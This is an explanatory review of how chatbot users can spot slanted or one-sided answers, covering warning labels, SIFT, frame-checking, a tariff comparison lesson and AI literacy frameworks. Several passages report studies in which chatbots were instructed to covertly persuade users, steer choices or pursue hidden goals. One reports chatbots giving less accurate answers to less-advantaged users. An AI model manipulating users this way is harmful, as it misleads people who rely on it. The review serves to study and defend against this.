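An explicit label in the right place doesn't always work. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside those books. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Shoppers are used to advertisements, and may see no harm in choosing a promoted book they like.

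Alerts of this kind look for something in the text, such as flattery, an appeal to authority or a warmer description of one hotel. They are better suited to catching loaded wording than omissions, which leave no phrase to highlight. To detect that an answer about the rent law left out the lost flats, the software would need its own standard for what the answer should include, and users would then have to trust that standard instead of the chatbot's answer.

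### Discernment and distrust

A warning that makes people resist slanted answers is useful only if they remain willing to learn from fair ones. Discernment means doubting slanted answers more than fair ones, so a reader who comes to doubt all answers equally has become more distrustful but no better at judging them.

Suppose a user reads 100 answers. Ninety are fair, and each moves the user 4 points towards the view the evidence supports. Ten are slanted, and each moves the user 4 points away from it. The average effect is 3.2 points in the right direction. A warning that halves the influence of every answer reduces this to 1.6, so the user learns less. If the warning halved the influence of only the slanted answers, the average would rise to 3.4. When most answers are fair, even a small loss of trust in them can outweigh the gain from resisting the slanted ones.

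In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party made the chatbot's truthful case for the economists' consensus 23 percent less persuasive. A stronger warning, which added information about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made it 28 percent less persuasive. Among people who had firmly held their misconception, 34.4 percent of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the stronger one. General trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly.

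The stronger message was itself accurate but slanted. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had given money to many Democrats. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers used only true statements and real photographs, so both versions would have passed a source check. But readers of the two versions would have come away with opposite ideas of Altman's politics, and both groups became less willing to accept what economists broadly agree on.

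Still, not everyone who resisted was reasoning badly. The chatbot was instructed to choose its arguments strategically, so its answers were one-sided even if they were true. One of the six misconceptions was that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. Someone who heard only about lost flats and fewer permits would be right to ask about the tenants who stayed. The warning reduced agreement with economists, but the experiment doesn't show whether people were rejecting good evidence or noticing that some was missing.

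Orchinik and Rand measured general trust in AI before and after the conversation, and their warnings did not reduce it significantly. The estimated fall was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 2.4. This should reassure anyone who fears that warnings will scare people away from chatbots. But someone can keep their general trust in AI and still discount everything a chatbot says in one conversation, including the fair parts. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show how a warned person would treat one that wasn't.

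A warning reduced one-sided persuasion by 48 percent in one study and the correction of misconceptions by only 28 percent in another. This gap may not show that people are discerning, because the studies used different warnings, topics and scales. The trials of live alerts don't settle the question either. Smith and colleagues gave all their participants a manipulative chatbot. The Paris chatbot also gave ordinary help, but the main result of that trial concerns only the chatbot's attempts to steer people.

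Vicente and Matute came closer to measuring discernment, because their simulated AI was right about most samples. In their first experiment, with 175 students, they told some participants that 20 percent of the AI's advice was wrong and others that 80 percent was right. The students who read about wrong advice made errors on 13 percent of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 29 percent for those who read neither message. The two groups did about equally well on the samples it got right. However, the students could see the correct diagnosis for themselves.

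The two messages state the same fact, so they are equivalence frames. Students who read that 80 percent of the advice was right made errors on 20 percent of the misleading samples, a rate between those of the other two groups. The researchers recommend stressing the risk of error, but their follow-up test found no significant difference between the two wordings.

### Message framing, prompt coaching and short lessons

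*Understanding and improving student recognition of AI bias in educational contexts* (Dao, 2025), a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, reports an experiment with an AI answer slanted mainly by omission. The 270 participants saw a request for help with an essay on great world leaders and the AI's reply, which named George Washington, Winston Churchill, Abraham Lincoln, Steve Jobs, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. A source check would confirm that all six were or are prominent leaders, but the list contains no women.

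Each participant also saw one of four messages about looking for bias. Each message described either what students gain by spotting bias or what they lose by missing it, in either their present studies or their future. People who read about losses agreed more strongly that the AI showed gender, racial and professional bias.

This doesn't establish that the messages about losses helped people detect bias. Everyone saw the same biased reply, so the thesis doesn't measure how often people would see bias in an unbiased one. Every group also got a message, so the thesis can compare the messages with each other but can't show that any of them worked better than no message.

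Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes a tool meant to teach people about bias while they use an image generator. It read each request, warned of possible bias and suggested new wording. When someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, it proposed "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead, explaining that the original request defined female beauty by appearance.

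Each of the 344 participants got bias coaching, advice on writing more detailed requests, or no coaching. The bias-coaching group reported more awareness of bias than people with no coaching, and more confidence in their ability to write good requests than either of the other groups. They also found the tool more frustrating than people with no coaching did. It flagged even a request for a cute toad, and some participants resented being corrected.

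Participants reported how they felt, and confidence is a poor measure of skill. The results don't show whether they could recognise a biased image, or whether they would write better requests later, once the coach was gone. The coaching also concerned the user's own wording, which helps with loaded questions but not when a neutral question gets an answer that leaves something out.

Short lessons have had mixed results even with errors. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites an earlier paper titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. A teacher can usually mark science answers and recommendations as right or wrong, so neither result shows that students would notice a one-sided answer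 about politics. Fisher and colleagues found some sign that people who know more about AI are harder to sway, but they didn't test whether teaching people about AI makes them harder to sway.

### Why the results may not apply to latent bias

In the main trials, researchers prompted the bias by setting the autocomplete tool to favour one side and telling the chatbots to change people's minds, steer their choices or pursue a hidden goal. None of these trials shows that a warning protects people from latent bias, the slant in a chatbot's ordinary answers.

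A warning that worked against a chatbot instructed to persuade might fail against one whose slant nobody intended. If the warning works by making people suspect a motive, it may have less effect when there isn't one. It could also mislead users, who may relax when a chatbot sounds calm and makes no recommendation because they were told to watch for persuasion. A warning that names the direction of the slant also needs evidence of that direction, and audits of the same chatbot can disagree about it.

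DiGiuseppe and Robison's milder political warning came closest to describing latent bias, since it attributed the bias to training data rather than an instruction. But participants then talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to persuade them. The warning also varied with each participant's party, so it can't have accurately described ChatGPT's lean for both groups.

Latent bias is harder to study partly because its effects are small. In Shu and colleagues' history experiment, the default AI summaries moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia. If a warning halved that effect, warned and unwarned readers of the AI summaries would differ by 0.07. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group, as many as in Orchinik and Rand's whole sample. They would also have to give the same warning to people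 who read a balanced account, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether it made readers more discerning or just more distrustful.

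## Methods proposed for teaching chatbot users

Warnings to be careful seldom explain what to do next. Teachers, librarians and media watchdogs have proposed procedures for users to follow, most of which began as ways of reading websites or newspapers. In some, the user checks where a claim comes from. In others, the user examines how a text presents its subject or compares several accounts.

### Lateral reading and SIFT

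Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what other sources say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University studied how professional fact-checkers do this, and Caulfield, in *SIFT*, describes a four-step method for students that grew out of their research. It was meant to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which readers apply to the page in front of them. AACE, an association for computing in education, explains the steps roughly as follows:

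1. Stop. Readers ask whether they recognise the source and know its reputation.
2. Investigate the source. They look up its expertise and its agenda before taking in what it says.
3. Find better coverage. They look for the best available source on the subject, or scan several to see where experts agree.
4. Trace. They follow a claim, quotation or image back to where it first appeared and see it in its original context.

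In *The SIFT method*, Willison (2025) adds that the first step includes noticing an emotional reaction to a headline, and that lateral reading belongs to the second and third steps.

Caulfield's *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* gives the example of a minimum-wage website that is a front for the restaurant industry. A student could study the site's layout and tone for a long time without discovering this, but might learn it in a minute by searching for the site's name. The student could then look for better estimates elsewhere.

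Caulfield reports that students who learned practical ways of finding a little more information did better than students who had traditional lessons about good sources and propaganda. Caulfield's explanation is that most students judge a source reasonably well once they know something about it, but they usually lack that information. The best courses included about seven hours of teaching, though Caulfield has also seen strong effects from two 45-minute sessions. Caulfield designed the method and gives no figures for these results, which concern websites and social media posts.

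SIFT can help users catch some slanted chatbot answers. A voter who looked up The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites in NewsGuard's audit of chatbot citations, might learn who was behind it. But investigating the source and tracing the figures would only confirm the slanted answers about the rent law, because their figures came from the housing office. Looking for better coverage could reveal the missing condominium conversions, but a reader who searches only for "rents up 11 percent" will probably find the same figure and stop there.

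### A version of SIFT for chatbots

Western University's *Critiquing Your Response when Learning with AI* applies SIFT to chatbots by having students ask when the model was last trained, which parts of the answer they most need to get right, and where their textbook covers the subject. These questions are mainly about correctness, but a student who reads the whole textbook page may also find something the chatbot left out.

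Caulfield's own revision goes further, starting from the view that people now see most claims without a source worth investigating. A team led by Caulfield studied Twitter posts about the Hamas attack of October 2023. Over three days, the six most-followed news organisations received 112 million views, while seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, nearly all sharing unsourced information, received 1.6 billion. Caulfield compares investigating such an account to questioning the mail carrier about the contents of a flyer.

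The draft, which Caulfield dates to March 2026, therefore has users put the claim into a chatbot immediately. They then ask follow-up questions about the evidence, request better sources, and finally open the links to check whether the chatbot represents them accurately. Caulfield says the draft still needs testing.

Asking a follow-up question about evidence is the step most likely to reveal slant. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield pasted in a post that blamed the bowling company Bowlero for the decline of local leagues. The first answer largely restated the post's argument. Caulfield then asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?" The new answer included the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, compared with about $50,000 from a league over a 36-week season. That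 comparison helps explain the company's decision, and a reader of the first answer would have had no reason to look for it. But many of the citations led to Reddit, so the claim still needed a source check.

Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests on AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, and scored the answers with an automated grader. Almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answers on average. The tests grew out of Google-funded work on the company's teaching materials. They measured the quality of the answers, not whether students learn to ask such questions or notice what the first answer omitted.

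A chatbot can also raise a point the user hadn't thought to question. When Caulfield uploaded a post about the size of the ancient walls of Benin, the obvious claim to check was that they were the largest archaeological structure in the world. The chatbot called that claim debatable, but also pointed out that the picture was wrong.

In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield has students ask a chatbot for a table that matches each piece of evidence with a rebuttal and rates its strength. One class examined a report that chocolate improves memory. The students found that the highlights of the underlying article mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. They then discussed which studies in the table seemed convincing.

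Caulfield answers the objection that the chatbot does the student's thinking. He argues that beginners could not come up with these possibilities themselves but can investigate them once they see them, and that with practice they will learn to find them on their own. This is a reasonable case for using the table as a starting point, but it is weaker as a defence against slant because the chatbot also chooses the table's rows. Students can challenge a weak rebuttal in the table, but they won't see a study that the chatbot left out.

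### Frame-checking an AI summary

Frame-checking starts with how a text presents its subject. Project Censored developed the method for news in a guide called *Beyond Fact-Checking*, which Briefly's *Framing the Feed* dates to 2024 and describes as originally written for students. Voitl and Roth list its three concerns as sourcing, language and missing context, and they recommend applying it to AI summaries too. For the answers about the rent law, those concerns lead to questions such as these:

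- Sourcing: Whose findings does the answer use, and which of the people affected does it ignore?
- Language: Does it say that "flats disappeared" or that owners converted them? Would the other side accept its adjectives?
- Context: What period do the figures cover, what do they compare, and what happened before?

Voitl and Roth add that users should look for a frame in their own questions too, such as "Why did the rent law fail?"

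*Framing the News* (Johnson, 2025), a Canadian lesson plan, gives students three headlines about crime in Canada in 2023. One says crime rose 3 percent, another that it rose 14 percent, and the third that it fell 25 percent. All three are correct because they compare 2023 with 2022, 2014 and 2003 respectively. A student who asks "Compared with when?" will notice that each headline leaves out the comparison year, even without seeing the other two.

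The lesson also uses a newspaper story about a seven-year-old in Florida whose school suspended her 36 times for refusing to wear a mask. Nearly all the quotations come from her mother and the rest from the governor's side. Nobody speaks for the school or for public health. Students can notice this gap from the article alone because they know that a suspension involves a school, though they can't learn from it what the school would have said.

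A list of questions can expose some omissions by showing readers where to look. It works less well on unfamiliar subjects, where readers don't know who should be mentioned. Johnson's handout therefore tells students to compare many outlets to find omissions, and the lesson has four to six groups each research the same issue in a different outlet.

AI summaries are harder to frame-check than news stories. A newspaper article usually names its author and the people it quotes. As Voitl and Roth point out, a chatbot isn't as transparent about who produced the information and how. It may also combine several sources in one sentence, so readers can't easily tell whose perspective they are getting.

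Caulfield's criticism of older media lessons also applies here. Caulfield imagines three groups of students who read that left-wing agitators burned down a warehouse. One group asks whether the wording is emotional or sounds like propaganda. Another looks for signs of a good source, such as an editor. The third searches for two minutes and finds that people had complained about the building's wiring for months. Caulfield expects the third group to do best. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that asking who is missing from an answer helps mainly when the reader then looks for them.

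Frame-checking can also produce false alarms. Every account involves selecting and ordering material, so a student with a list of framing techniques will find some even in a fair answer. To show that an answer is slanted, the student has to show that its selection and ordering favour one side, which usually requires comparing the answer with a second account.

### A lesson on the tariffs

Comparison exercises give users a second account to check the chatbot's against. The teacher Timothy Cook describes a simple one in his blog post *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, which has the same title as the study of science lessons. Cook asked ChatGPT to explain morality and the leading thinkers on it. The answer named eight thinkers, all from Western traditions and seven of them men. Cook noticed that it left out Confucian, Buddhist and Islamic ethics, as well as Ubuntu philosophy from southern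 Africa, but a student who had never heard of these might not have.

A fuller lesson could use a question from Princeton's audit of ChatGPT: how have the tariffs affected the country? Suppose a class gets this invented answer, and that every statement in it is true:

> Since the tariffs took effect, customs revenue has risen by $30 billion a year. Steelmakers have hired 6,000 workers, and two foreign carmakers have announced new factories.

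The class could examine it in six steps. The times are rough guesses.

| Step | What it can reveal | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what a fair answer should cover, before asking | Subjects the answer leaves out | 5 minutes | The whole class may overlook the same subject |
| Ask the neutral question and check two figures | False figures and mismatched dates | 20 minutes | Accurate figures can still favour one side |
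| Ask separately for the best case for and against | Facts missing from the neutral answer | 10 minutes | The chatbot decides what each side's case is |
| Ask another company's chatbot | Differences between models | 5 minutes | Both models may share a slant |
| Repeat with memory on and off | How much answers vary, and perhaps personalisation | 15 minutes | Chance differences can look like personalisation |
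| Read committed advocates of each side | Arguments and groups the chatbots left out | 45 minutes | Advocates make false claims, and some groups have none |

Students need to write their list before they read the chatbot's answer, because the answer influences what they think of afterwards. Suppose a class lists what a tariff could affect: shop prices, government revenue, jobs in protected industries, jobs in firms that buy imported materials, and exports. The chatbot's answer covers only revenue and protected jobs. Without the list, few students might have noticed that the other three were missing. But if no student thinks of farmers who lose foreign customers, the list may lead the class to accept an answer that also ignores those farmers.

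When students check the figure of 6,000 steel jobs, they should ask which tariffs it concerns, when the count began and what else changed. A building boom might have created the same jobs, and an official employment table can't rule that out. Students need a study that estimates what would have happened without the tariffs, but they may not be able to judge such a study.

Half the class then asks for the strongest evidence that the tariffs have helped the country, and the other half for the strongest evidence that they have harmed it. Each student uses a new chat so that earlier messages don't influence the reply. USC Libraries advises users to reorder the items in a prompt and compare the results, and to avoid leading language, but this exercise deliberately uses leading questions in opposite pairs. If the critical answer mentions higher shop prices and lost farm exports, students can ask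 why the neutral answer mentioned neither.

A chatbot asked for the other side of a debate also determines what that side is. It may present a debate over tariffs as one between protectionists and free traders, and leave out a union that supports tariffs on steel but opposes them on car parts. Students can ask who disagrees about the tariffs and over what, but the chatbot also produces that list, so only outside material can show that someone is missing.

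Equal space can mislead too. Suppose a reliable estimate shows that the tariffs cost households $40 billion a year and raise wages in protected industries by $5 billion. An answer that gave each effect one paragraph without the amounts would look balanced, but readers might think the effects were similar in size. Johnson's handout gives a real example of false balance. From the 1970s, the tobacco industry sought equal time for the claim that cigarettes don't cause cancer, although nearly all scientists agreed that they do. Students should therefore ask how large each effect is and how many researchers accept it.

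Asking a second chatbot is easy, but agreement between the two proves little, since both may leave out the same subject, such as farm exports. A disagreement is more useful because it gives students something specific to look up.

The memory step needs the whole class. Suppose 15 students ask with memory on and 15 with it off, and 10 of the first group and 5 of the second get an answer that mentions shop prices. Even if memory made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about one time in seven, so the step mainly teaches students how much a chatbot's answers vary.

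Reading what advocates publish takes the longest of the steps but best overcomes the limits of the others. A steelmakers' association, a retailers' federation and a farmers' group each have a reason to publish what the others leave out, though students still have to check the figures each group gives. People with no organisation to represent them, such as those who might have found work in a factory that never opened, may not be mentioned in any of these publications.

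To discourage false alarms, the teacher should also include an answer that covers all the main effects fairly, without revealing which one it is.

Without a teacher, the same steps could make bias worse. *How AI can fuel confirmation bias* warns that people may prefer to use AI to confirm what they already believe, and that chatbots are good at producing elaborate justifications for it. A supporter of the tariffs could ask one chatbot after another until one gave a favourable answer, and then feel they had made a thorough comparison. Deciding in advance which questions to ask, and reading every answer, would make this harder.

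### What official frameworks expect of learners

On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD presented the final version of their AI literacy framework for schools. According to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version adds expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with classroom examples.

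The AILit Framework has 19 competences and mostly covers accuracy and bias in separate ones. To evaluate a chatbot's output, intermediate students check its "accuracy and relevance" against trusted sources, for example by comparing restaurant recommendations with other sources to find out whether any are outdated or invented. For bias, they explain how data or design can produce "unfair or skewed outcomes for certain groups", with facial recognition as the example. A student could meet both expectations without having to recognise a paragraph that is accurate but one-sided.

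Some of the advanced exercises come closer to teaching students to recognize slant. In one, students compare different AI-written interpretations of a historical event and argue for the one they would use. In another, they examine screenshots of chatbots for features that may be designed to persuade, such as overly agreeable replies. A teacher could easily extend either exercise to cover what chatbots leave out, but the framework doesn't explain how.

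The OECD will include media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* (2026) reported the publication of the draft framework in February. In April, ACER (2026), an Australian research organisation, announced that it would lead the development of PISA 2029 in more than 90 countries and economies.

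Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, write that "even accurate information can be misleading". They expect competent students to consider "what information and perspectives might be missing", and intermediate students to identify accurate information presented in a misleading way. One suggested activity is a comparison check, in which students look for differences in tone, bias or emphasis between journalists' accounts of current events and AI summaries.

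The draft also lists two possible questionnaire scales. One measures vulnerability to false information, and the other measures vulnerability to "misleading statements that are not explicitly false". If both are kept, researchers could find out whether students who resist falsehoods well also resist misleading truths. But the scales are only examples, and the OECD expects to revise its descriptions of student levels after a pilot study and a field trial. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recommend giving the whole area of analysis and evaluation only about a quarter of the test time, so just a few questions may cover slant.

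UNESCO's 2024 framework for students is more general. Its twelve competencies fall under four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. None of these separates slant from factual error.

### What researchers have tested on slanted answers

No trial appears to have taught people SIFT, frame-checking or comparison exercises and then measured whether they recognised slanted chatbot answers. Caulfield reports success with SIFT, but on material other than chatbot answers, and Johnson's lesson is a teaching plan without results. The trials that used one-sided chatbots or writing assistants tested warnings and live alerts, mostly against bias that researchers had deliberately prompted.

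Exercises in comparing a chatbot's answers have the strongest indirect support. Professional auditors find slant this way, and the Stanford raters detected a lean when they saw several answers to the same question. But the auditors had hundreds of answers, and the researchers gave the raters the answers to compare. Neither result shows that, a month after one lesson, a student will open a second chat to compare answers without being asked.

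### Who should do the checking

The tariff lesson takes about 100 minutes for one question. If 100,000 people each did it, it would take about 80 years of full-time work, much of it spent repeating the same comparisons. A small team of auditors could test the question far more thoroughly and publish the results for everyone. This is a strong argument against leaving most of the checking to users.

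Relying on users' vigilance could also be unfair. Voitl and Roth describe a February 2026 MIT study in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. If those users also have less time or training for checking, a policy that relies on vigilance will protect them least. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that even people who spot a chatbot's errors on subjects they know may go on trusting it on subjects they don't.

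Ghosh and colleagues propose changing the chatbot's design. They blame part of the problem on a single confident voice that delivers a finished answer, and suggest showing several "personas" side by side, each with a different perspective. On the tariffs, a user might see replies from a steelworker, a shopkeeper and a farmer without asking for them, so the designer would already have done part of the comparison.

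The proposal is based on a review of other research, and Ghosh and colleagues call for studies with real users. The evidence so far is mixed. Americans on both sides approved of answers that gave each side a paragraph, but one-sided search summaries changed people's attitudes even when balanced results appeared on the same page. The personas would also usually share one underlying model. If that model tends to omit farm exports, its farmer persona may talk about fuel prices instead, and users may mistake the three personas for independent sources.

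Companies could also name the owner of each site a chatbot cites. An ownership label would have shown readers in Alaska who owned the local-looking sites. However, it would not reveal when a chatbot makes a slanted selection from a neutral source, and the experiment with sponsored e-books suggests that people may ignore labels.

Errors are easier to regulate than slant. According to Voitl and Roth, a Munich court issued a preliminary ruling in June 2026 that Google was liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. To rule that a true summary of the tariffs was slanted, a court would need a baseline, and a government that set it could favour itself. Rules that required companies to publish audits, give outside researchers access and disclose who owns their sources would avoid making officials judge balance.

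Audits, ownership labels and sets of personas all depend on informed users. Audits of the same chatbot can reach different conclusions, so readers need to know what each one compared. Users benefit from an ownership label only if they understand why a trade association might leave something out, and from a set of personas only if they ask who is missing. Voters also have to care about audits before politicians will require them.

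It would be sensible to give each task in checking for bias to whoever can do it best. Companies can compare answers across millions of conversations, which no user can see. Independent auditors can check the companies' claims, and regulators can make sure the auditors have the access they need. Users know which answers matter to them, such as those affecting a vote, a mortgage or a quarrel with a friend, and can save the slower comparisons for those. The AILit Framework already includes part of this division in what students should know, since it says AI systems should be "understood, audited and regulated".
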